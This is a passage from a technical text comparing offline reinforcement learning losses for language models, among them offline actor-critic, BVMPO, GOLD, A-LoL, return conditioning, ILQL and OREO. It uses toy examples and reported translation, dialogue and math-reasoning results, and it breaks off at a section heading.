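Gulcehre and colleagues tried three alternatives to the cloning loss in ReST's Improve step, applying the reward filter before each one. Filtering first limits how much a weight can add. In the toy case, exponentially weighting the responses that pass the 0.7 filter, at a temperature of 0.2, raises D's share from 25% to 48% but the mean reward only from 0.85 to 0.90.

Offline actor-critic is the most direct of the three. The "actor" is the policy and the "critic" is a value function, and the loss multiplies each token's log-likelihood by its estimated advantage:

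$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \big(R - \hat{V}^\mu(s_t)\big)\, \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

The weight is proportional to the advantage, so when the advantage is negative, training makes the token less likely. ReST adapted the version in *AlphaStar Unplugged*. Its simplest form replaces the final reward with the value estimate at the next step, so a token's weight is the change in predicted score that the token causes. It also multiplies the weight by the importance ratio $\pi/\mu$. Nobody knows the probabilities behind human players' moves, so the method first trains a cloned policy to estimate $\mu$.

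Whether this worked depended on the critic. When the critic tracked the value of the policy being trained, training diverged, and the agent's win rate rose at first and then fell as the policy moved further from the data. The study's offline rules did not allow the test games needed to decide when to stop early. With a fixed estimate of the behaviour policy's value, the win rate stayed high. This offline actor-critic won 93% of its games, against 84% for cloning and 90% for cloning with fine-tuning on top players' wins, although each figure comes from a single training run. The reinforcement learning loss applied to only two of the seven components of each action, and the cloned policy supplied the others.

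A fixed critic estimates the behaviour policy's values, which become out of date once training changes how the model continues a response.

For ReST, Gulcehre and colleagues trained a separate transformer as a value network, which predicted the final return from the source sentence and the translation so far. They dropped V-trace, which truncates importance ratios, because it did not improve on the plain advantage in early trials. On the training data, the value network's predictions had a rank correlation above 99% with the reward model's scores. They point out that the network does not have to generalise, since all the learning is offline.

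That correlation may indicate a problem. The correct value of a short prefix is the average score over many possible endings, so it cannot closely track the score of each one. A network that recognised a stored translation from its first few words could instead predict that translation's own score. The advantage would then be close to zero, and the policy would learn almost nothing. The reported figure combines short prefixes with nearly complete translations, so it cannot rule this out.

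More ordinary critic errors also matter because the weight is linear. Without an importance ratio, a critic that is too low by 0.1 everywhere adds one-tenth of the cloning loss on every training sample, good or bad. A critic that is too high by 0.1 subtracts the same amount, which pushes down the probability of the whole training set. An exact importance ratio would cancel these effects on average but make the updates noisier.

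### V-MPO weights with an anchor

Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *V-MPO*, return to exponential weights but combine them with a filter. Their method keeps the half of each batch with the highest advantages and normalises the weights over that half:

$$\psi(s, a) = \frac{\exp\big(A(s,a)/\eta\big)}{\sum_{\text{top half}} \exp\big(A(s',a')/\eta\big)}$$

Training then maximises the policy's log-likelihood of the retained actions, using these weights. If a batch contains A, B, C and D in the behaviour policy's proportions, the top half consists of B, C and D. At a temperature of 0.2, keeping only that half raises the mean reward from 0.78 to 0.82. Song and colleagues report that discarding the lower half improved learning substantially.

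The temperature $\eta$ is learned during training. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_\eta = \eta\,\epsilon + \eta \log\Big(\text{mean of } e^{A/\eta} \text{ over the top half}\Big)$$

which settles where the weights are $\epsilon$ nats away from equal weighting. Researchers therefore choose a distance, and the temperature adapts as the advantages grow or shrink. A further KL constraint stops each update from moving the policy too far from a recent copy of itself.

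Song and colleagues sampled nearly all their data from the current policy. To use the method on stored translations, Gulcehre and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the cloned policy, $\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, and called the result Behavior VMPO (BVMPO). The policy starts as the cloned policy, and a separate value network starts from an estimate of the behaviour value. The coefficient $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0.00001 during training. This schedule stabilised training without a noticeable loss of performance. By the end the penalty has almost no effect, so how far the policy moves from the cloned policy depends partly on how long it trains with a small $\lambda$.

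BVMPO needs a value estimate, a distance $\epsilon$ for the weights, a limit on the size of each update and a schedule for $\lambda$. It is also more sensitive to value errors than advantage-weighted regression. At a temperature of 0.2, underestimating the value of one prompt by 0.1 multiplies the weights of its responses by 1.65. In BVMPO, the same error can also move mediocre responses into the top half of the batch and push out better responses to other prompts, so those better responses contribute nothing.

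### Confidence as a weight

GOLD, short for "generation by off-policy learning from demonstrations", has a different origin. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, wanted to learn from human-written texts without a reward model. They started from the policy gradient with importance weights and made two simplifications. The product of the ratios of all tokens so far was slow to converge and sensitive to settings, so they kept only the current token's ratio. The human writers' probabilities were unknown, so they treated the denominator as a constant. The update is then

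$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx \sum_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\; \hat{Q}_t\; \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

GOLD gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. If every demonstration has a reward of 1, its gradient is the one that Wu and colleagues derived five years later as Dynamic Fine-Tuning, apart from GOLD's safeguards against very small weights and sudden changes in them.

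The estimated future reward $\hat{Q}_t$ is the sum of the probabilities, or their logarithms, that a model trained by ordinary cloning assigns to the next few tokens of the demonstration. A token therefore gets a higher estimate if what follows it is typical human text. Pang and He cut the sum off after five steps to reduce variance. They also subtracted a constant baseline and tuned two lower bounds, one for the confidence weights and one for the probabilities in the reward.

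On a task of writing questions about a passage, cloning scored 14.23 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human references. GOLD scored 14.96 with the constant reward and 16.10 with summed probabilities. But its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out human text, rose from 29 to 158. The model got better at producing one good question but much worse at covering the range of questions people write. It also depended less on careful decoding, scoring 15.38 BLEU when it sampled from its 20 most likely tokens at each step, compared with 10.08 for the cloned model.

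None of this requires an outside scorer. In their GOLD runs, Gulcehre and colleagues used a cloned model to look five steps ahead, and longer horizons did not help. As they describe these runs, the reward model seems to be used only to filter the samples. ReST's comparison of GOLD with cloning therefore tests two ways to imitate the same filtered samples, and it is weak evidence about whether graded rewards help.

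The change of data also undermines GOLD's reward estimate. Pang and He warn that the cloned model can give high probability to poor text, so they rely on its probabilities only for human demonstrations. Most of ReST's training texts are the model's own samples, for which a high probability mainly indicates that the text is typical of the model. In the toy case, after filtering at 0.7, C is three times as probable as D, so a confidence weight favours C, the worse of the two.

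### One advantage for the whole response

Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, avoid token-level values altogether. Their method, Advantage-Leftover Lunch (A-LoL), treats the response as a single action and weights its log-likelihood by

$$\big(R(x, y) - \hat{V}(x)\big)\cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},\, 1 - \epsilon,\, 1 + \epsilon\right)$$

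The value now depends only on the prompt. A small network on top of the frozen reference model predicts it, after training on the scores of the reference model's responses to a validation set. The method discards responses with a negative advantage and keeps the "leftover" data, which have a positive advantage. The importance ratio is clipped to stay close to 1, because the unclipped loss fluctuated wildly. Other variants set the ratio to 1, compute it token by token, or replace it with a KL penalty.

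Without the ratio, A-LoL keeps only responses that score above the average reward for their prompt and weights each by how far it exceeds that average. In the toy case it discards A and gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.22, 0.52 and 0.26. The mean reward is 0.79 and the effective sample size is 30%, both slightly better than with exponential weights at a temperature of 0.2. Baheti and colleagues also sample training examples in proportion to their advantage. In their pseudocode the advantage then counts twice, once in the sampling and once in the loss, which raises the toy case's mean reward to 0.87 and lowers its effective sample size to 19%.

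An error in the value estimate moves the threshold for keeping a response. If the estimate for the toy prompt were 0.10 instead of 0.42, A would stay in the training set and the target's mean reward would fall from 0.79 to 0.62, counting the advantage once. An estimate above 1.0 would remove the prompt from training. Errors cannot build up along the response, because each prompt has only one estimate. The drawback is that every token of a kept response has the same advantage, even tokens that are mistakes.

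A-LoL also suits a sparse reward better than GOLD does. To include GOLD in their comparisons, Baheti and colleagues had to replace its per-token reward with the score of the whole response.

### Asking for a high reward

The reward can also enter the model as an input. In return conditioning, the network sees each response's score $g$ alongside the prompt and learns to predict the tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, g)\Big]$$

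When the reward is an input, the model trains on both good and bad responses, each paired with its score, and at test time the user requests a high score. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for control tasks and games. It needs no value function, temperature or importance ratio, but the user has to choose which score to request.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive what this training produces with unlimited data:

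$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \mu(a \mid s)\, \frac{P_\mu(g \mid s, a)}{P_\mu(g \mid s)}$$

Conditioning on a requested score also weights the behaviour policy, in this case by how much more likely that score becomes after the action. In the toy case, a request for 1.0 always returns D and a request for 0.8 returns C. A request for 0.9 has no defined answer because no stored response has that score, so the network has to interpolate.

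A related approach, outcome-conditioned cloning, labels data with the outcome achieved instead of a numerical score. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that it can reproduce reward-weighted regression exactly. Suppose each response is labelled a success with probability equal to its reward, and the user always asks for success. The toy target is then 0.24, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.12. Its mean reward is only 0.57 because A is still labelled a success a fifth of the time.

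They also found that repeating the procedure can make the policy worse. If the data come from a policy that was pursuing several different outcomes, training first averages the behaviour for all of them and only then reweights it. The averaging can harm the policy more than the reweighting improves it. In a small example with two tasks, one cycle lowered the reward by 13%, and in some environments each further cycle makes the policy worse. The problem disappears if all new data are collected while requesting the one outcome that matters. For a language model trained over several sampling rounds, that means always sampling with the high-reward request.

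Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning finds the best policy if the environment is deterministic, the requested score is the best achievable one, and the data contain that score for every starting point. Text generation with a fixed scorer meets the first condition. The other two are harder to meet because the best achievable score varies by prompt and is usually unknown.

When a policy takes a requested score as input and is trained on finite data, a bound on its shortfall in reward grows in inverse proportion to the probability of that score. In one constructed deterministic task of $H$ steps, requesting a modest score makes the worse first action more likely, and only very high requests favour the better one. The behaviour policy reaches such high scores with probability at most $10^{-H/2}$, or one in ten billion for 20 steps. A method that learns the value of individual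 steps avoids this problem because it needs examples of each good step rather than of a complete good sequence.

In that analysis, cloning the top few per cent of the data has almost the same weakness. Return conditioning can learn from the low-scoring examples that a filter throws away, but it has to model behaviour at every score, which may require a larger network.

In their experiments, return conditioning did worse when successes were rare in the data. Each dataset came from random walks that drifted away from a central goal on a plane, scored with one of three rewards. Return conditioning did well when the reward rose smoothly towards the goal, but had difficulty when only the goal region earned a reward. When a surrounding ring also carried a penalty, almost no path in the data had a positive total reward, and the trained policies never achieved one.

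Gulcehre and colleagues cite this work to explain why their own Decision Transformer runs brought no notable improvement over supervised training, pointing to its finding that such methods tend to do badly with sparse, continuous rewards. The explanation only partly fits. High scores were rare in the point-mass experiments, whereas ReST's reward is sparse only in its timing. Good translations were common, with the supervised German–English model already averaging 70.9 out of 100. Continuous scores may be the larger difficulty, since nearly every stored translation has a different score and the network must learn how behaviour changes from one score to the next. A fixed high requested score would also be unreachable for some source sentences. Gulcehre and colleagues do not describe how they set up these runs, so it is unclear how much each of these causes contributed.

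## Learning the value of each token

The weights and filters described so far act mainly on whole responses. Where a value estimate appears, as in advantage-weighted regression, it only changes how strongly training imitates a stored token. Value-based methods instead learn how much reward each possible next token leads to, and use those estimates to choose tokens. In a control task, this lets an agent combine good steps from several attempts, even if no single attempt was good throughout. Whether it helps with text depends on how accurate the estimates are and whether different stored responses contain good parts that can be combined.

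### Observed scores and estimated scores

The simplest target for a value function is the response's final score, which is called a Monte Carlo target. For every prefix of a stored response, training moves the estimate $V(s_t)$ towards that score. Over many samples, the estimate settles at the average score of the responses that share the prefix. In the running example, the estimate for "In" settles at 0.85.

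Bootstrapping uses one value estimate as the target for another. Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang point out in *ReST-RL* (2025) that the Q-value of a token equals the value of the prefix it produces, because each token leads to one known prefix and the reward comes only at the end. The bootstrapped target for a prefix is the current estimate for the prefix one token longer, except at the last token, where the target is the actual score.

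Q-learning, the classic value-based method, bootstraps with the Bellman backup:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \;\leftarrow\; r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

With no discounting and no reward before the end, this sets a token's value to the value of the best token that could follow it. Repeating the backup carries the best final score back to the start of the response, so "In" has a value of 1.0 and "The" a value of 0.5. These are the scores to expect from a policy that always takes the best-known token. If the backup instead uses the next token in the stored response, it recovers the averages, 0.85 and about 0.31, which are the scores to expect when the behaviour policy finishes the response.

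### Tokens that nobody tried

The maximum in the backup ranges over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that no stored response contains at that point. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains why this is a problem. The network learns Q-values only for tokens in the data, but the backup uses the token with the highest estimate, whose value the network often overestimates. An online learner would try that token, get a poor score and correct the estimate. An offline learner never tries it, so the error remains and the next backup copies it to the preceding token.

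A large vocabulary makes this worse. Suppose all 32,000 tokens have a true value of 0.5 after some prefix, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.9.

Kumar and colleagues' remedy, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty to the squared error of the backup:

$$\alpha\,\Big(\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} \;-\; Q(s, a_{\text{data}})\Big)$$

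The first term pushes down the Q-values, especially the highest ones, and the second pushes up the Q-value of the token in the data. An unseen token gets only the downward push. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the average Q-value under the learned policy does not exceed that policy's true value, and that the necessary $\alpha$ shrinks as the data grow. However, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the 2020 tutorial, notes that the method tends to underestimate values excessively.

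For a language model, the CQL penalty is the ordinary next-token loss with Q-values in place of logits. As the penalty's weight $\alpha$ grows, the Q-values approach the logits of a cloned model, so CQL on tokens is a compromise between Q-learning and behavioural cloning.

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine took another route in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021). Their method never evaluates an unseen action. It learns a separate state value $V(s)$ from the Q-values of actions in the data, using a lopsided squared error:

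$$L_\kappa(u) = \big|\kappa - \mathbb{1}[u < 0]\big|\, u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, errors in both directions count equally and $V$ settles at the mean. A higher $\kappa$ penalises $V$ more for being too low than for being too high, so it settles at an expectile above the mean. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the highest Q-value among the actions in the data. The Q-function bootstraps from $V$ at the next state, so training never computes the maximum explicitly. Advantage-weighted regression then turns the values into a policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, concludes that offline learning can improve on the data without maximising over actions the data doesn't support.

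*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends setting $\kappa$ to 0.7 to balance exploiting the best observed actions against the risk of trusting noise in a finite sample. In tests reported in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high $\kappa$ reduced implicit Q-learning's total return by 16.2%, and omitting reward normalisation reduced it by 17.2%.

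### Implicit language Q-learning

In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to language models and called the result ILQL. It uses three transformers, each the size of GPT-2 small. The first clones the whole dataset to approximate the behaviour policy. The second predicts values through two Q heads, each with one output for every token in the vocabulary, and a V head with a single output. The third is a copy of the second that moves 0.5% of the way towards the current network at each update. It supplies the Q-values from which the V head learns. The method uses the lower of the two Q heads' estimates.

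For each token in a stored sequence, the value network minimises

$$\big(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t, a_t)\big)^2 \;+\; L_\kappa\big(\bar{Q}(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)\big)$$

where $\bar{Q}$ comes from the slow copy. The second term moves the value of the prefix towards an upper expectile of the Q-values of the stored tokens. The first moves each stored token's Q-value towards the value of the prefix that follows. Repeating the two carries the final reward backwards.

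The method then leaves the cloned model as it is and shifts its probabilities during decoding:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \mu(a \mid s)\; e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}$$

Snell and colleagues call $1/\beta$ a multiplier and mostly tried values of 4, 8 and 16, plus an infinite value that removes the cloned model's influence. $V(s)$ is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled and matters only during training.

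In the running example, this method uses the behaviour policy's average values and a multiplier of 4 to raise the probability of starting with "In" from 20% to 68%. The same shift at the next choice raises the probability of D after "In" from 25% to 43%. The mean reward rises from 0.42 to 0.73 without changing the cloned model's weights.

A cloned model gives a small probability to nearly every token, and the Q-values of tokens outside the data are unreliable. The decoding rule multiplies any error in these values by 16 and exponentiates it, so one large error could make a nonsensical token the most likely. Snell and colleagues therefore add the CQL penalty to the Q heads. They set its weight by hand, at 1.0 for a dialogue task, 0.25 for Reddit comments and 0.0001 for the word game Wordle, and report that the exact value was not critical.

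Advantage-weighted regression, the original way to extract a policy from the value function, proved somewhat unstable. On the dialogue task it scored −5.96, compared with −5.57 for the decoding rule, and its scores varied about six times as much across settings. Training a policy with GOLD's update on the same value function gave −7.58.

| Method | Wordle | Dialogue, original reward | Dialogue, yes/no penalty | Reddit, toxicity | Reddit, upvotes |
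|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | −2.61 | −5.25 | −10.85 | −3.51 | 4.87 |
| Filtered cloning | −2.38 | −5.07 | −7.48 | −0.74 | 7.06 |
| Average values ($\kappa = 0.5$) | −2.23 | −5.14 | −5.91 | 0.00 | 6.23 |
| ILQL | −2.13 | −5.21 | −5.57 | 0.00 | 9.83 |

Higher scores are better. In Wordle, the agent loses a point for each wrong guess at a hidden word. The data came from 214,930 games posted on Twitter, with guesses filled in to match the published colours. In the dialogue task, the agent asks questions to identify an image, and the yes/no penalty subtracts two points for each question answered "yes" or "no". The Reddit models write a single reply to a comment or post. In the last column, they learned from real votes, and a separate model predicted whether each reply would get a positive number of votes.

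The methods scored almost the same on the original dialogue reward, for which the data were already close to optimal. The large gains from value learning appeared when the penalty made most of the questions in the data bad. This supports value learning when the data fit the reward poorly, though the evidence comes from a task with several turns.

The Reddit tasks come closest to aligning single responses. On toxicity, average values did as well as ILQL, so the more optimistic backup gave no further improvement. Both beat filtered cloning, which never trains on toxic comments and so gets no direct information about what to avoid. Sharper decoding may explain part of the gap, because Snell and colleagues chose the best multiplier from values up to 32, while the cloned models had no such control. In a small user study, raters judged the replies at a multiplier of 4 more diverse than those at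 32 in 282 of 289 comparisons.

ILQL's lead was much larger when the reward came from upvotes, but upvotes are noisy human reactions, not the output of a fixed scorer. ILQL also took about twice as long to train as ordinary cloning, and it needs two networks to generate text. The base model was only GPT-2 small, so the results are better evidence about the mechanism than about how ILQL would perform today.

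### Value losses for reasoning

Later work moved to mathematical reasoning, where a solution has many steps and a checker gives a final score. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same KL-penalised objective that produced the exponential weights. Its method, OREO (Offline REasoning Optimization), trains a value network alongside the policy.

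The value that suits this objective is a "soft" one, halfway between an average and a maximum. If the reference model is the behaviour policy, it is

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big]$$

This is the earlier $\beta \log Z(x)$, computed at every prefix instead of only at the prompt. The optimal policy then satisfies the soft Bellman equation,

$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1}) = r_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

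$r_t$ is zero before the final token, so the growth in a token's probability should depend only on how much the token raises the soft value. In the running example at a temperature of 0.2, the soft value is 0.61 at the prompt and 0.87 after "In". The optimal policy therefore multiplies the probability of "In" by about 3.8, from 0.20 to 0.76. C and D also have a combined share of 0.76 under exponential weighting of whole responses.

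OREO adds up the equation from each token to the end of the response, which leaves

$$V(s_t) = R - \beta \sum_{i \ge t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

The value network learns to predict the right-hand side. The policy changes the current token's probability to close the remaining gap, treating the later log-ratios as constants. A KL penalty stabilises training. If a solution fails at a point where the value network predicted success, its tokens become less likely.

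This loss is derived from a Bellman equation but does not bootstrap. Its target uses the observed score and the policy's log-probabilities rather than a value estimate for the next prefix, so an error in one estimate cannot propagate through hundreds of others.

Wang and colleagues compared OREO with DPO and with filtered cloning, which they call rejection sampling. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and MATH contains competition problems. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

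| Method | Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B, MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 |
| Filtered cloning | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 |

OREO leads filtered cloning by 2.0 to 2.4 points in all four columns. When Wang and colleagues ran three rounds of sampling and training, filtered cloning began to level off by the third, while OREO kept improving. On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, OREO completed 79.1% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 68.7% for filtered cloning. In familiar rooms the gap was only 1.4 points.

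Unlike filtered cloning, OREO learns from failed solutions and assigns values to individual tokens. A response-level variant learns from the same failures but enforces the equation only at the prompt. It scored lower than the token-level version on maths, so token values seem to improve results beyond what learning from failures achieves. A variant that treated each reasoning step as one action did about as well as the token-level version, and slightly better on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggest that per-token value estimates may be noisy enough to interfere with training.

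The model can also use the value network after training, by writing several possible continuations at each step of a solution and keeping the ones with the highest values. Keeping seven candidates at a time improved accuracy over greedy decoding by a relative 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on MATH. In one example, the estimated value fell from 0.816 to 0.385 when the model added incorrectly.

In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) adapt Q-learning to the language model's own logits, which avoids a separate value network. They report that applying a Q-learning update directly to the logits is ineffective. One obstacle is that adding 5 to every logit leaves the policy unchanged, whereas adding 5 to every Q-value raises the predicted reward for every token by 5. Another is that a pretrained model's logits initially reflect how common each continuation is, which has no fixed relation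 to reward. Their modified loss, derived from Bellman equations, works token by token on stored data. They report good results on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, and on BFCL-V3, a test of calling software functions.

### What a long response does to a value estimate

These methods have problems that are much more severe in text than in a board game. With one-step bootstrapping, only the last token's value is trained directly on the score, and each earlier token's value is trained on the estimate for the next token. ILQL's slow copy of the network moves 0.5% of the way toward the current network at each update, so it lags about 200 updates behind. If every prefix had its own entry in a table, a reward would need roughly 60,000 updates to travel back through 300 tokens. A neural network generalises across prefixes, which can spread the reward faster but can also spread errors.

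Discounting also weakens the signal from later rewards. Snell and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.99$, which reduces a reward 300 tokens away to about 5% of its original value.

The data also cover few of the possible next tokens. Even if a thousand stored responses shared a prefix and each continued with a different token, they would cover only about 3% of a 32,000-token vocabulary. A few words later, a prefix usually belongs to only one response, so the data contain only one next token for it. A Q head still outputs 32,000 values at that prefix, but only one has a target from the reward. A method could avoid the Q head by evaluating $V$ on each extended prefix, but comparing every candidate token would then take 32,000 passes through the network.

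Finally, a value head has more to learn from scratch than the policy does. A pretrained language model's output layer already predicts which tokens are plausible. To make a value network, developers usually replace this layer with an untrained one that outputs a single number. The layers underneath still represent the text, but the new layer hasn't been trained to predict how likely a half-finished solution is to succeed. Starting from a reward model helps somewhat, although a reward model has mostly learned to judge finished responses.

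### Measuring the error

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured how accurately PPO's value network estimates the value of partial solutions. The network was trained alongside a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model on MATH. To estimate the true value of a partial solution, they let the policy finish it 256 times, then compared the fraction of correct answers with the network's prediction.

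The network was biased, often rating hopeless partial solutions as good and promising ones as bad. The share of its predictions that fell within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to 65% during training. Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the network gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected by chance.

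The network's errors grew as solutions got longer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the network to rely on memory, but later steps vary too much for that.

The usual diagnostic, explained variance, had not revealed any of this. It measures the share of the variation in outcomes that the network's predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained value function. Both findings can hold because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 0.4 between problems, but only 0.1 between possible next steps in the same problem. A network that recognised each problem's difficulty but ignored the solution would explain 94% of the variation in these values and still rank the steps at random.

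PPO's value network has to follow a policy that keeps changing, whereas an offline value network estimates the values of a fixed behaviour policy. The offline network might therefore do better than PPO's, but it gets no fresh data near the responses that the trained policy now prefers.

### Attempts at repair

VinePPO removes the value network. Text generation can restart from any prefix, so the method samples nine new continuations from each reasoning step and uses their average score as the value. These estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70–90% of the time. Nine samples can be this accurate only because many partial solutions are nearly certain to succeed or fail. If the true value is 0.5, the nearest possible averages of nine right-or-wrong answers are 0.44 and 0.56, and both miss by more than 0.05.

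The extra sampling makes each training iteration take up to twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. Even so, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took on the larger model and one-third on the smaller. The two methods used the same settings, tuned for PPO, and differed only in how they estimated values. This is good evidence that the value network had been limiting PPO's performance.

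VinePPO is an online method, but an offline method could estimate values the same way by sampling continuations from the behaviour policy once and storing their average scores. For a solution with ten steps, nine continuations per step would require 90 extra completions. Filtered cloning would be a stronger competitor if it had the same completions, because it could add the successful ones to its training data.

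Zhoubian and colleagues keep a value model but make its task easier. They finish training the policy, freeze it, and then train the value model on averages collected by a tree search. They treat each line of text as one action, so there are far fewer decisions to evaluate. The value model guides search when the system answers a question, but it is not used to train the policy. On coding benchmarks, this pipeline outperformed search guided by a model that scores only finished answers.

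*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model's pretrained knowledge to estimate the advantage of each action. The model reads what happened after an action and writes feedback on that action. The method then adds the feedback to the policy's prompt and uses the change in each action's log-probability as the advantage estimate. In a one-dimensional game of fetching a key and opening a door, the method needed about 100 times fewer samples than Monte Carlo estimation for comparable accuracy. It relies on a short list of possible actions at each step and trains online over many turns, so this reduction in samples may not carry over to a long written solution.

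### Responses share only their beginnings

Even a perfect value function might help little on single responses. The standard argument for value learning is that it allows stitching. Suppose one stored path through a maze starts well but ends badly, and another starts badly but ends well. If they cross at some square, a value-based method can join the good start to the good finish and find a route that nobody has taken, whereas cloning the better path would also copy its mistakes.

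Text has no such crossings, because its states form a tree. Once two responses differ by a token, they never reach the same state again, even if every later token is identical. So any path through the tree that uses only stored tokens is a stored response.

In a small example tree, the behaviour policy begins with token a or token b, each half the time. After a, one continuation in five scores 1 and the rest score 0, while every continuation after b scores 0.5.

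| How the value is computed | Value of a | Value of b | Preferred first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour average | 0.20 | 0.50 | b |
| Expectile, $\kappa = 0.7$ | 0.37 | 0.50 | b |
| Expectile, $\kappa = 0.9$ | 0.69 | 0.50 | a |
| Soft value, $\beta = 1$ | 0.30 | 0.50 | b |
| Soft value, $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.68 | 0.50 | a |
| Repeated max-backup | 1.00 | 0.50 | a |

A policy that follows the behaviour averages chooses *b* and earns 0.5. The averages are correct for the behaviour policy, which chooses a bad continuation after *a* four times out of five, but an improved policy would not do that. The repeated max-backup values *a* by its best continuation, so the resulting policy chooses *a*, then the good continuation, and earns 1.

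Filtering gives the same answer without a value function. With a threshold just above 0.5, it keeps only the response that scores 1, which makes up a tenth of the samples. A model that clones this response perfectly starts with the token *a* and finishes correctly. The two methods agree on any tree of this kind when the scorer is fixed. The max-backup finds the path with the best ending, which is the best stored response to the prompt, and a high enough threshold for that prompt selects the same response.

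Exponential weights on whole responses likewise match the soft values. At a temperature of 0.2, both give $a$ a probability of 0.71. But implicit Q-learning prefers $a$ only if $\kappa$ exceeds 0.8, so it picks the worse branch at the commonly recommended setting of 0.7. The result also depends on how the text is divided into tokens. If the lucky continuation after $a$ required two equally unlikely choices instead of one, the expectile at 0.7 would be applied twice, raising the value of $a$ from 0.37 to 0.43.

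Snell and colleagues use a similar tree to argue for repeated backups. In their example, reviews that begin "The movie was" are mostly positive and those that begin "The movie wasn't" are mostly negative, but the most positive reviews also begin "The movie wasn't". Averaging over behaviour hides these reviews, just as it hides the good continuation of *a*. This is a sound argument against relying on averages, but not for preferring Q-learning to a filter when the task is to write one review and the scorer always gives the same review the same grade.

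### What generalisation could add

The argument treats every prefix as a separate entry in a table, which no neural network does. Two solutions to an equation may use different words but reach the same intermediate line, so they are formally in different states even though the remaining problem is identical. A network that represented these states similarly could learn from one solution that the line is worth reaching, and from the other how to continue from it. It would then be stitching the solutions together based on similar meaning instead of identical text.

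A value network might also generalise across prompts. If dividing by an expression that could be zero ruins solutions to many problems, the network could learn to give that step a low value in a new problem. It could also discourage the step that went wrong in a failed solution while preserving the sound steps before it. A cloned policy generalises across prefixes too, but only from the responses that passed the filter.

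OREO's comparison of token-level and response-level losses supports this possibility. If the model could fit every response exactly, both losses would produce the same policy, so the token-level version's higher accuracy must come from how the network learns and generalises. VinePPO adds evidence from online training, where it had the highest test accuracy when every method used 64 samples per question. GRPO and repeated filtered cloning were less accurate, and the filtered cloning overfitted towards the end of training.

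However, stitching responses together by meaning requires reliable value estimates far into a response, where solutions have diverged and no stored prefix matches exactly. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the value network's errors were largest there.

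## Measured comparisons on single responses

Gulcehre and colleagues compared their losses on machine translation, partly because good scoring models for translations already existed. They used three datasets, each with a different language pair and model size.

| Dataset | Translation | Candidates per source sentence | Samples from one Grow step | Source sentences for evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
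| IWSLT 2014 | German to English | 100 | 16 million | 7,466 |
| WMT 2020 | Chinese to English | 25 | 890 million | 2,000 |
| Web Domain (internal to Google) | English to Chinese | 1,000 | 3 million | 6,000 |

The fixed reward was Metric X, a model that scores a translation using only the source sentence and the translation itself. Gulcehre and colleagues avoided scorers that also use a human reference, because those give higher scores to translations that resemble the reference, even when the reference contains a mistake.

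### Cloning against the other losses in translation

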